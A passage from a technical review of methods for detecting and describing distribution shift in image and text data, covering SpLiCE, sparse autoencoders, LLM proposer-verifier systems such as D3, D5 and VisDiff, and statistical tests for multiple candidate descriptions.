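Bhalla and colleagues tried SpLiCE on a gradual shift in Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs from model years 1991 to 2012. They decomposed the photographs from each year and plotted the weights of "yellow" and "convertible", as shares of the total weight, next to the true percentages of yellow cars and convertibles. The weights closely tracked the percentages, including during a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s. The weights have no meaningful unit, though, so they show that yellow cars became more common but not how common they were.

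The test also started from two concepts that the researchers had picked. A small test on Waterbirds comes closer to discovering an unknown shift. In the training part of this dataset, land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water, while the backgrounds in the validation and test parts are more balanced. SpLiCE's decompositions differed two to four times as much between the training and validation parts as between the validation and test parts. The concept with the largest weight for land birds in the training part was "bamboo", at 0.0196, against 0.0007 for water birds. In the validation part, the two weights were 0.010 and 0.008. Someone who knew nothing about the dataset could have learned from this word that the backgrounds had changed.

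Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, tracked the same cars with the internal parts of a CLIP model. In the version of CLIP that they studied, the final image embedding is a sum of contributions, one for each pairing of a neuron in the last convolutional layer with one of the attention heads that follow it:

image embedding = Σₙ Σₕ r(n, h).

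Each contribution r(n, h) lies in the joint image-text space and stays close to a single direction, so it can be compared with text. The measurement for "yellow" used the five pairs (n, h) whose directions were closest to the text embedding of "yellow", and took the size of their contributions relative to the size of the whole embedding. One pass of the model over each image gives this measurement for every pair.

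The average correlation with the true labels was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". Bu and Gandelsman describe this as a correlation between the yearly proportions, but they used the point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no label to a continuous score. The figures may instead reflect how well the scores identify, for example, yellow cars within a year. They can't be compared with SpLiCE's results because Bhalla and colleagues gave a plot but no correlation.

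The method works less well in reverse, when the operator starts with a pair that has moved and looks for a word to describe it. One pair responded most strongly to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Its closest words were "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", and none of its words related to clothing. Another responded to people, and its leading words were "cnn", "cto" and "varsity". Many pairs also respond to several unrelated things. The method is therefore better suited to following a concept the operator has already named.

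### Lists that a model learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of concepts. It is a small network that takes in an embedding, or the internal activations of a language model, and tries to reproduce it from a few active features. In the common "top-K" version, with x for the input,

features = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), and x̂ = W_dec · features + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc computes a value for each of many thousands of features. TopK keeps only the K largest, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec builds the reconstruction x̂, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖². Because only a few features can be active at a time, many of them come to represent one recognisable thing, such as Arabic text. The features start without names, so a language model compares examples that activate a feature with examples that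 don't, and writes a label describing the difference.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use these features to compare collections of text. They pass every document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and an existing SAE with 65,536 features. A feature counts as present in a document if it is active on at least one token. For each feature, they subtract the share of documents that have it in one collection from the share in the other, and keep the 200 largest differences above three percentage points. A language model writes a new label for each of these features from ten documents that have it and ten that don't, then merges overlapping labels into at most ten statements. Another language model judges every document against each statement, and the result is the difference between the two collections in the share of documents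 judged to match.

They used this to compare AI models' answers to 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 ended with an offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than any other frontier model compared. When they added a line telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was in deployment, its answers broke programming problems into explicit steps 18 points more often. They also compared five generations of OpenAI models and found that answers offered personalised follow-ups from GPT-4.1 onwards. A company that monitors a chatbot would want to know about changes like these after an update.

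Jiang and colleagues also ran tests where they knew the true difference. In one, the collections were film descriptions of different genres, and in the other they were answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in a new tone. GPT-5 compared the SAE's top five features with the true difference, giving one point for a match and half a point for a related answer. The SAE scored 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. A baseline in which GPT-5 read both collections and described the main difference in a sentence scored 0.90 and 0.78. So an SAE offers no clear gain in accuracy when there is a single large difference between two collections that fit into a prompt.

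The SAE did better in harder comparisons. Two baselines used a language model to compare answers to the same prompt and then summarise or cluster the differences. The SAE's statements described differences that were judged larger on average than those the baselines found. When one model was compared with many others, more of the SAE's statements also held up. With only two collections, the usual case in drift monitoring, about the same share held up, and together they covered about as many documents as the baselines' statements or slightly fewer. However, the SAE doesn't need matched answers to the same prompts, which these baselines relied on and a stream of new data doesn't provide.

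Costs follow the same pattern. The table gives the millions of tokens that each method processed.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against many | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| With and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is seven- or eightfold with many models and about twofold with two collections. It grows as documents are reused, because the SAE processes each document once, while the baselines must process it again for each comparison. A monitor that compares each new month's documents with the same reference set would benefit in the same way.

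*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a text predicts an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one. If the outcome is whether a text comes from the deployment set, the method describes a shift. Movva and colleagues report that it produces about twice as many significant findings on real datasets as earlier methods, and uses a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods that rely on language models.

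The selection step can use LASSO, a form of regression with the same kind of penalty as SpLiCE. LASSO selects features jointly, so a feature that repeats another tends to drop out, whereas a list of the largest frequency differences keeps both. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that this step can use any statistical model, which makes it easy to hold other variables fixed. An operator could include the hospital ward in the regression to find features that changed within wards, as in the matched comparisons of the previous section. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adds formal tests suited to thousands of features at once.

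### Different runs, different lists

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an SAE's list is an inventory of what the underlying model represents. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

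By this measure, two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on a small language model, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs of the smaller kind, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. These unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An older type of SAE, which penalises total activation instead of keeping the top K, gave more stable results, and so did longer training. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) accepts the finding and suggests that the pressure to keep few features active may suppress some of them at random.

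If a bank's chatbot starts getting questions about a new kind of fraud, one SAE may have a feature for that fraud, while another may spread the change over "bank accounts", "urgency" and "phone calls". Two teams using different SAEs could then describe the same shift differently. Retraining the SAE halfway through the year would also break the comparison with earlier months, so monitoring should use a fixed SAE and fixed labels.

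Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) partly answer this objection in *Position*. They argue that an SAE only has to generate candidate concepts. Once a concept has a name, one can label the data for it directly and discard the activations, so a description based on an unreliable feature will fail this check. This works well for false descriptions but doesn't help with missing ones, since nobody can check a description that the SAE never generated. Pooling candidates from several SAEs would help, but Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features unique to one SAE falls only slowly as more are added.

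Peng and colleagues also concede that SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting a concept specified in advance. In one evaluation on 113 classification tasks, a classifier trained on SAE features did no better than one trained directly on the language model's activations. An operator who already knows what to watch for, such as a new scanner, should train a classifier for it or ask a model about it. The case for an SAE is strongest when nobody knows what has changed.

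### What a fixed list leaves out

A fixed list suits routine monitoring because the same images, model and list give the same scores each time. Analysts can therefore plot a concept's score from month to month, as with the yellow cars. But when the list lacks the right entry, the method returns the nearest ones it has. Sometimes these combine well, as when SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". They can also mislead. SpLiCE's main concepts for photographs of kimonos included "doll", although all the photographs showed real people.

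Some gaps arise because the vocabulary contains only one- and two-word phrases. It has no entry for "red-breasted merganser", for example, and Bhalla and colleagues found that adding ImageNet's class names improved classification significantly. The vocabulary also can't express a relation such as "the tip of the tube is too high". Replacing the vocabulary with one of the same size from different captions made almost no difference on everyday images. But both vocabularies came from ordinary web photographs or everyday scenes, so the result is weak evidence of how much the choice of vocabulary matters in radiology.

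Descriptions can also miss changes that a method's designers don't regard as meaningful. SpLiCE's theory treats camera orientation and lighting as noise that a good description should ignore, though in practice its concepts included some of these details, such as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite". After a change of scanner, this noise may be all that differs. SpLiCE's reconstructions kept most of the classification accuracy but often matched the original embeddings no better than reconstructions from a random vocabulary did, so the concepts leave a large part of each embedding undescribed.

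Learned lists have gaps of this kind too. Of the 65,536 features in the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used, about 4,000 had no label. They suggest that the labels may be missing because Goodfire, the company that developed the SAE, removed many features related to harmful content. If so, a monitor built on this SAE could miss a rise in harmful messages, the kind a chatbot's operator would most want to know about.

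An operator can roughly estimate how much the list has missed by fitting the change in the average embedding, z̄_dep − z̄_ref, with the embeddings of the concepts that moved most. If these concepts account for only a small part of the change, the list doesn't describe most of the shift. Adding concepts helps only if someone can guess which ones are missing, which is the reason to have a language model generate candidates from the data.

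## Generating candidate descriptions with language models

In 2019, researchers built a new test set for ImageNet by trying to repeat the original collection process. Models trained on ImageNet were 11% to 14% less accurate on the new images, for reasons that remained unclear. When Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on the two sets, its top description of the new set was "photos taken from Instagram". This is plausible because the new images date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million users to 300 million, and the original images are older. Dunlap and colleagues only conjecture that this style of photograph explains the lost accuracy. Few people would have put the phrase on a list of concepts in advance, but a language model could propose it because it was given descriptions of images from both sets.

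### Five texts from each set

Researchers first developed this method for text. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues built a system, which later papers call D3, that gives GPT-3 five texts from each set and an unfinished sentence comparing group 1 with group 0. GPT-3 might continue with "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This is a poor candidate because the verifier checks one statement at a time on individual texts, but the continuation combines two claims, the second of which is about a whole group. D3 therefore blocks words such as "group" and stops GPT-3 at the first comma or full stop, which leaves "is more positive".

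D3 builds 30 prompts, ten at each of the three levels of selection described earlier, and takes two completions from each prompt, giving 60 candidates. The verifier scores them, and the system returns the best five.

GPT-3 had not been trained specifically for this task, so Zhong and colleagues created training data. They wrote ten descriptions, had GPT-3 suggest more, and ended up with 302, ranging from "loves school" to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each description, and paid annotators removed the ones that didn't fit. The researchers fine-tuned the proposer to recover a description from five texts that fit it and five that did not, and fine-tuned the verifier on the same data.

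The benchmark had 54 text classification tasks, such as sorting texts by topic or stance. For each task, the system compared the two classes, and the researchers checked whether any of its top five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as a human's description. They didn't know which version of the system had written each description.

| Proposer | Fine-tuned proposer | Verifier | Tasks with a close match |
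|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | no | 7% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | yes | 31% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | yes | yes | 61% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | yes | yes | 76% |

Without fine-tuning, the proposer often produced a good candidate among its 60, but the system needed a verifier to find it. Fine-tuning the proposer then doubled the success rate. A system that could only return descriptions from the training list succeeded on 19% of tasks, so the fine-tuned proposer was doing more than repeating memorised descriptions. The best system's 76% success rate includes near misses, such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". It falls to 57% when only descriptions with mostly the same meaning are counted.

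Zhong and colleagues also applied D3 to real distribution shifts between datasets for the same task. Two of these, SNLI and MNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, and D3's description of SNLI was "describes a picture". Its description of a third dataset, which tests reasoning about quantities, was "contains a higher number of number words". Zhong and colleagues also used D3 to compare two collections of paraphrases, one from Twitter and one from the question-and-answer site Quora. In D3's descriptions, the Twitter texts were more often about news stories, and a Quora text "contains a question".

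All these answers are right, but they describe large differences that the researchers could already explain. The paper gives them as examples, without a success rate. A more surprising result came from a dataset that several research teams had used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. D3 described the objective class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the subjective class as "is a quote from a film review". The researchers checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its sentences did come from these two sources.

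Later systems still divide the work between a proposer and a verifier, as D3 did, but D3's components are now out of date. Models that follow instructions have replaced GPT-3, and later proposers usually work from a prompt, without fine-tuning for the task. They are also no longer limited to five texts.

### Telling the proposer what the user wants to know

A proposer tends to describe whatever stands out most if it has no information about its user. Zhong and colleagues therefore added the user's goal to the prompt in their 2023 system, D5. The goal includes where the two sets came from, who is asking and what they want to understand.

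To test whether this helps, the researchers made SYND5, a set of 300 artificial problems in which an irrelevant difference competes with the relevant one. Suppose the goal is to find out how two sets of texts differ in topic. Between 60% and 100% of the first set is about sport, and the same share of the second is about art, but the first set is also entirely in English and the second entirely in French. The right answer is "is sports-related", although "is in English" separates the sets at least as well. The researchers used another language model, Claude-v1.3, to judge whether the system's answer was equivalent to the right one.

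With GPT-4 as the proposer and a verifier choosing the final answer, D5 was right 27% of the time when it had the goal and 15% when it didn't. With the older text-davinci-003 as the proposer, the figures were 12% and 2%. The goal clearly helped, but even the best accuracy was low, though the grading counted answers that were merely similar as wrong. The verifier's design may also have contributed, because it ignored the goal and chose the candidate that best separated the sets. A single candidate that mentioned English, out of 60, could beat every candidate about sport. An operator could avoid this by having a language model remove irrelevant candidates before the verifier ranks them.

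The researchers also collected OpenD5, which contains 675 real problems with no known answer. They include comparisons of airline reviews, presidential speeches and student essays. For 100 of these problems, three of the researchers rated candidates for relevance without knowing which prompts had included a goal. They rated 79% of the candidates as fully relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it did not, a gain of 27 percentage points, although the paper describes it as 31%. The raters agreed only moderately, but each gave higher ratings to candidates from prompts with goals.

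Relevant candidates can still be repetitive. For example, D5 returned one description about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff. If an operator sees only the top five descriptions, duplicates like these can displace a description of a different change, so it makes sense to merge them first.

An operator of the mammography system that recalled too many women might write: "Set A contains this month's mammograms. Set B contains the ones we used to set the recall threshold. I monitor the system for the screening service and want to know what has changed in how staff take or process the images. Ignore printed dates and labels." The last instruction should discourage the useless answer about the date stamp, but the stated goal would also steer the proposer away from changes in the women themselves, which might be the real cause. An operator who doesn't yet know the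 cause should run the proposer several times, with one goal about equipment, another about patients and a third covering any difference.

### Captions, grids and averages

When the data are images, the proposer can work from the images themselves, their embeddings or captions. Dunlap and colleagues compared the three in 2023. They ran each proposer for three rounds, with 20 images from each set and ten candidates per round, and ranked the results with the same CLIP verifier.

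The caption proposer used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to write a short caption for each image. GPT-4 read the 40 captions and listed differences. The grid proposer arranged all 40 images in a single picture, with one set in the top two rows and the other in the bottom two, and asked a vision-language model how the halves differed. Dunlap and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The embedding proposer computed

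difference = mean embedding of set A − mean embedding of set B

and passed the result to BLIP-2's language model, which turned it into words as if it were the embedding of an image.

In 37 of the test pairs, one set had a distinctive style or setting, such as sketches or scenes in fog. The other 150 pairs were web photographs in three levels of difficulty. An easy pair might be dogs in a park and cats in a park, a medium one SUVs and sedans, and a hard one people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. GPT-4 scored each description 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it partially matched and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average score of the top description (Acc@1), followed by the average of the best score among the top five (Acc@5).

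| Test pairs | Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Grid (GPT-4V) | Grid (LLaVA-1.5) | Subtracted embeddings (BLIP-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style or setting | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.85 |
| Easy | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.69 |
| Medium | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.13 / 0.33 |
| Hard | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.12 / 0.23 |

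Dunlap and colleagues write that captions did better "by a large margin". This is true in most rows against LLaVA-1.5 and the subtracted embeddings, but not against GPT-4V, whose top description was at least as good except on the hard pairs. There are only 50 hard pairs, so the captions' lead of 0.61 to 0.57 is a difference of two right answers. Dunlap and colleagues chose captions for VisDiff because of this small advantage and because GPT-4V cost more.

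They suggest that the grid loses visual detail because each of the 40 images takes up only a small part of it. Captions lose information too, but they think GPT-4's reasoning made up for it. Subtraction works when one set has something extra. For example, subtracting "an image" from "clipart of an image" leaves "clipart", which is why this proposer did well on styles. It doesn't work for "cat" and "dog", because subtracting one from the other leaves nothing a language model can put into words.

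Subtracting average embeddings would also work poorly for many real shifts. If 5% of the deployment images show a new feature, the difference between the averages contains only a twentieth of that feature's effect on an embedding. With 20 images from each set, ordinary variation between images could easily hide it.

Dunlap and colleagues also varied the caption proposer's settings. On the hard pairs, results improved as the number of captions from each set rose to 20, then got worse. They suspected that GPT-4 missed information in the middle of long prompts. More rounds helped, but little after the third. Longer captions did not help overall. Switching from BLIP-2, which wrote about 41 characters per image, to LLaVA-1.5, which wrote about 391, raised Acc@1 from 0.78 to 0.84 on styles but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.51 on hard pairs. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered scores by seven or eight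 points on easy and medium pairs and by only one on hard pairs.

These results are specific to 2023 models, which have since been superseded. Newer vision-language models can take many separate images in one prompt, which avoids the grid's loss of detail. Newer language models handle much longer prompts, so the best number of captions may no longer be 20. Larger samples are worth testing in any monitor built today.

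### What captions leave out and what they add

In one case, VisDiff failed to tell a set of images of cupcakes with buttercream from a set with fondant. BLIP-2's captions were too generic to mention the icing, so GPT-4 could not find the difference. Dunlap and colleagues expect prompts written for a particular field to help. For chest X-rays, an operator could ask the captioning model to describe the patient's position, any tubes or wires, the contrast, and the markings at the edge of the image. But this brings back some of the weakness of a fixed list, since the captions will mostly cover what the operator thought to ask about.

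The proposer may describe the captions instead of the images. One of GPT-4's candidates was "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", even though VisDiff's prompt included the instruction "Do not talk about the caption" and specified properties of "the images (not captions)". The prompt also included corrected examples of bad candidates, such as "More realistic images" changed to "realistic images", so that each candidate would be true or false of a single image.

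Dunlap and colleagues expected the problem to shrink as language models got better at following instructions. But *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used a VisDiff prompt with the same wording about images and captions as a baseline. In 2026, *RadDiff*'s differences between older and younger COVID-19 patients included "more frequent mention of hyperinflation and emphysema-like features", which describes text rather than an X-ray. RadDiff used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, so a larger one might have avoided this. The operator can have such candidates rewritten as statements about the image, for example "the lungs are overinflated", before the verifier checks them. The check is essential because a captioning model may use a word more often for one group even if the finding is no more common there.

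Captions also differ systematically depending on which model wrote them. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL caption the same 10,000 images. They trained a small language model to identify which model wrote each caption, and it was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In tests with three of the models, it was still right more than 95% of the time after another model had paraphrased the captions. With only the keywords from each caption, accuracy was 93%.

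The keyword result matters most for monitoring because it shows that the models differ in what they describe as well as in how they phrase it. Claude often mentioned the lighting, and Gemini the camera angle. Gemini averaged 5.2 basic colour words per caption, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o.

Suppose a hospital captioned its reference images with one model and now uses another for new images. The proposer could generate candidates such as "more colourful" or "taken from a lower angle" even if only the captioning model has changed. A verifier that scores the images themselves should reject many of these candidates, but they would still take up places on the list that real differences could have filled. A verifier that relies on the same captions might confirm them.

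The same model should therefore caption both sets, using the same prompt. Using the same version of the model is also sensible, although Tao and colleagues compared different models, not successive versions of one. Jiang and colleagues found that answers from five generations of OpenAI models differed in style, so captions might differ too. If the provider has updated the model, the operator can caption the reference images again. This takes little compute when the proposer uses only 20 images from each set.

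### Asking follow-up questions

Asking more questions about the images can recover lost detail. *ImageSet2Text* presents a system that describes a whole set this way. In each round, it takes ten random images, and GPT-4o-mini writes a question about one aspect of them, such as the colours in a desert landscape. A vision-language model answers the question for every image. GPT-4o-mini then summarises the answers as a hypothesis, such as "the desert is golden yellow", and suggests what to ask next.

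Ten images may not represent the set, so the system also prepares more general versions of the hypothesis with the help of WordNet, a database that links words to broader and narrower terms. "Warm colour", for example, is a more general version of "golden yellow". The system tests the versions on the whole set with CLIP, starting with the most general, and keeps the most specific one that holds for at least 80% of the images. The accepted facts form a graph, which determines the next question.

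The researchers described each set in VisDiff's test pairs with a separate graph and gave VisDiff's proposer the two graphs instead of BLIP-2's captions. Acc@1 rose from 0.88 to 0.90 on easy pairs, from 0.75 to 0.77 on medium ones and from 0.61 to 0.66 on hard ones, which is one to three more right answers per 50 pairs. The new descriptions were better in five of six cases where VisDiff had failed. When the researchers asked for 30 differences at once, the proposals became meaningless, so they asked for 15 in each of two rounds.

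The 80% threshold suits test pairs in which nearly every image in a set shares the distinguishing feature, but it is less suitable for a deployed monitor. If X-rays from portable machines rise from 2% to 11% of the stream, "portable X-ray" will fall below the threshold in both sets, and neither description will include it. An operator could lower the threshold, or first find the cluster that grew and describe only that. Asking questions about both sets together might also help, so that a feature enters the graph when its frequency differs between them.

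*ImageSet2Text* also tests averages and grids by captioning 116 groups of images, each with a known shared caption. A language model judged whether the new caption was equivalent to the known one. LLaVA-1.5 succeeded for 28% of groups when it saw one image, 20% when it saw a grid of 16, and 10% when it was given the average embedding of the whole group. The paper's own system reached 34%. Averaging performed poorly even though there was no second set to subtract. But one image was enough for many groups because every image in a group had the same caption, so the test is weak evidence about how well these methods describe subtle features that only some images share.

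### Reading the images directly

*RadDiff* gives its proposer both captions of chest X-rays and the X-rays themselves, arranged in grids. Adding the images raised Acc@1 from 29.8% to 33.3% on 57 test pairs, a gain of two correct answers. On the 13 hardest pairs, Acc@1 fell from 7.7% to zero, a loss of one correct answer. These changes are too small to show whether the images helped.

In *Visual Chronicles*, Deng, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave images directly to Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger scale, to find out what had changed in New York and San Francisco between 2011 and 2023. They had 20 million Google Street View photographs of each city, but Gemini could take at most about 8,000 images at once. When they gave it random batches of that size from New York and combined the answers, they got fewer than ten trends, all of them very common changes such as scaffolding going up and coming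 down. A larger prompt therefore does not solve the problem of rare changes. An 8,000-image batch contains only one in every 2,500 of the city's photographs, and few places appear in it more than once.

Dividing the work by location gave better results. For each location, Gemini received an average of about 20 photographs, taken from roughly the same viewpoint and arranged by date, and listed what had changed and between which images. In a check on 200 locations, 81% of the changes Gemini reported were real, and it found 90% of those that people had labelled. Gemini produced about three million descriptions of local changes in each city. The system grouped similar descriptions into possible trends, then checked which trends had enough examples.

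One trend in San Francisco was "The support of the overpass was painted blue", with 481 cases since 2020 and five before. A web search confirmed that the city had repainted a freeway. Tables and chairs outside shops and restaurants also became more common, with 1,482 additions in 2020–2022 and 668 in the three years before.

The researchers also asked Gemini and GPT-4o to name trends without showing them any photographs, and the models gave general answers such as "Increased focus on sustainability". Any proposer that is given the context carries a similar risk. If an operator's goal mentions a new scanner, the model can write sensible candidates about scanners that aren't based on the images. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by having Gemini identify the photographs in which each change appears, so that people can look at them. A drift monitor could also require its proposer to identify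 the images that show each change.

A model that reads images directly helps only if it can detect the change. A new scanner may alter only contrast, noise or sharpness, and a model that recognises objects well may still miss this. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the real difference between two images from plausible false ones, covering changes in meaning, printed text and low-level visual features. An operator could build a similar test by slightly altering the contrast or sharpness of old X-rays from the local archive and checking whether the proposer detects the difference.

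Most monitoring systems can't use the street-view method because new images rarely show the same subjects as the old ones. Breast screening is an exception, since many women return every few years. A proposer could compare each woman's new mammogram with her previous one, and changes that recur across many women would suggest a change in the equipment or in how staff take the images. The comparison would have to allow for ageing, which affects everyone who returns. It would also miss any change caused by women attending for the first time.

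## Checking candidate descriptions against the data

A proposer works from only a few dozen images, so some of the differences it describes will be accidents of that sample. The verifier therefore scores each candidate on many individual examples from both sets. The choice of verifier can matter as much as the choice of proposer. In *RadDiff*'s tests on chest X-rays, the best-matching candidate in the list scored 0.78 on average, but the top-ranked one scored only 0.10 when general-purpose CLIP was the verifier. Using CheXzero, a CLIP-style model for chest X-rays, raised the top-ranked score to 0.29, although the list of candidates was no better.

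Leaving out the verifier lowers accuracy. On VisDiff's hard pairs, Acc@1 fell from 0.61 to 0.54 and Acc@5 from 0.80 to 0.68. On D5's artificial problems, the verifier's choice among GPT-4's candidates was right 27% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice.

Truetsch and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model can propose differences and rank them in a single pass. They gave Qwen3-VL 100 images from each set. On cleanly separated sets, it did almost as well as a separate verifier (Acc@1 of 0.53 against 0.56). It did worse on sets assembled by CLIP, which contained more images that didn't fit (0.49 against 0.64). When the researchers shuffled the two sets together completely, so that no difference remained, the single-pass method still returned the original difference in 35% of cases. They suggest that the model could still distinguish two kinds of image in the mixture. A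 verifier that averages over each set finds the two kinds equally common in both sets.

### Pairs, questions and similarity scores

D3, the 2022 system for text, compares examples in pairs. Its verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, which reads one text from each set and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Let V(y, d, r) be 1 if the model answers yes when deployment text d is sentence A and reference text r is sentence B, and 0 if it answers no. A model may lean towards yes whatever the texts, so D3 asks again with the texts swapped and computes

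h = ½ · (V(y, d, r) − V(y, r, d) + 1).

The value of h is 0.5, chance level, if both answers are yes or both are no, and 1 only if a yes is followed by a no. The candidate's score is the average of h over 400 random pairs and is accurate to about five percentage points. Comparing pairs suits descriptions such as "is longer", which can't be true or false of a single text.

Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier on the human-written description for each of their 54 tasks. Its accuracy was well below 1, though some of the descriptions were imprecise. They also note that it detected hyperlinks in spam less reliably than a simple rule would. Code is the better verifier when a few lines can check a candidate, such as one about text length or image brightness.

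A second approach is to ask a model a yes-or-no question about one example at a time. D5 uses Flan-T5, a language model the researchers fine-tuned to imitate crowdworkers' judgements. For images, Dunlap and colleagues tried asking LLaVA-1.5 "Does this image contain…?", followed by the candidate. They also tried giving a caption of the image to a language model, Vicuna-1.5, and asking whether the caption contained the concept. If v is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the difference in mean v between the two sets estimates s(y), the score defined in the first section.

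VisDiff's final version uses CLIP instead, with the cosine similarity between image and candidate as v. Cosines have no natural unit, and their spread varies from one sentence to another, which makes their averages hard to compare across candidates. VisDiff therefore ranks candidates by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores:

AUROC(y) = share of pairs (d, r) with v(d, y) > v(r, y), counting ties as one half.

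Suppose three deployment images have cosines of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.19 with "chest drain", and three reference images have 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17. The means differ by only 0.023, which is hard to interpret. But the deployment image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings of a deployment image with a reference image, so the AUROC is 0.78. The choice of measure made a modest difference in VisDiff's results. On its easy pairs, ranking by AUROC gave an Acc@1 of 0.88, and ranking by difference in means or by p-value gave 0.83. On its hard pairs, AUROC gave 0.61, difference in means gave 0.60 and p-value gave 0.58.

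The main advantage of embeddings is that they take less computation. With M candidates and N images, a joint embedding model needs about M + N passes, while a question-answering model needs M × N. For 30 candidates and 20,000 images, that is 20,030 passes compared with 600,000. Sampling 500 images from each set reduces the question-answering model's passes to 30,000 and measures each difference to within about six percentage points. An operator could also rank the candidates with embeddings and use the question-answering model only on the top five.

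### Which verifier ranks best

Dunlap and colleagues compared the three image verifiers with the same proposer (BLIP-2 captions and GPT-4). The table shows Acc@1 followed by Acc@5.

| Test pairs | CLIP similarity | Questions about the image (LLaVA-1.5) | Questions about the caption (Vicuna-1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style or setting | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.70 |
| Easy | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.60 / 0.92 |
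| Medium | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.77 |
| Hard | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.61 |

Asking questions about captions gave the worst results, as expected, because a caption omits much of the image. CLIP's lead over LLaVA-1.5 was largest on the hard pairs. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's continuous scores, which can show that one image fits a description slightly better than another even when both would get the same yes-or-no answer. But the two methods used different models as well as different types of score, so LLaVA-1.5 may just have been poor at recognizing fine detail.

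A current vision-language model might do much better, especially if the verifier used the model's probability of answering yes as a continuous score. Truetsch and colleagues did not test this, and chose an embedding model, SigLIP 2, partly because of the 2023 comparison. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trains a small vision-language model to judge captions that another component has subtly altered. It reports that such models still often miss small mismatches between an image and a description. CLIP has its own problems with wording and outliers, which a later section covers.

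### Thirty candidates and one threshold

Even a perfect verifier will find small differences between two random samples from the same source. VisDiff, like GSCLIP, therefore applies a t-test:

t = ŝ(y) / √(σ²_dep/N_dep + σ²_ref/N_ref),

where ŝ(y) is the measured difference in means, N_dep and N_ref are the numbers of deployment and reference examples, and σ² is the variance of the scores within each set. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two distributions really have the same average. VisDiff discards candidates whose p-value is above 0.05.

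This threshold lets through 5% of candidates with no real difference behind them. VisDiff usually tests 30 candidates. If none described a real difference and the tests were independent, at least one would pass with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79,

and 1.5 would pass on average. Real candidates overlap, so the tests are not independent. "Tubes", "wires" and "medical devices" will tend to pass or fail together. This makes it less likely that any false candidate passes, but when one does, others may pass with it and appear to confirm it.

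The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 30 candidates, each needs a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The probability of one or more false findings is then at most 5%, no matter how the tests are related. But real, modest differences often fail to meet the stricter threshold, especially when the list is long. For the 3,700 candidates in the GSCLIP example, the threshold would be about 0.000014.

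An operator who can tolerate a few false leads may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q / M,

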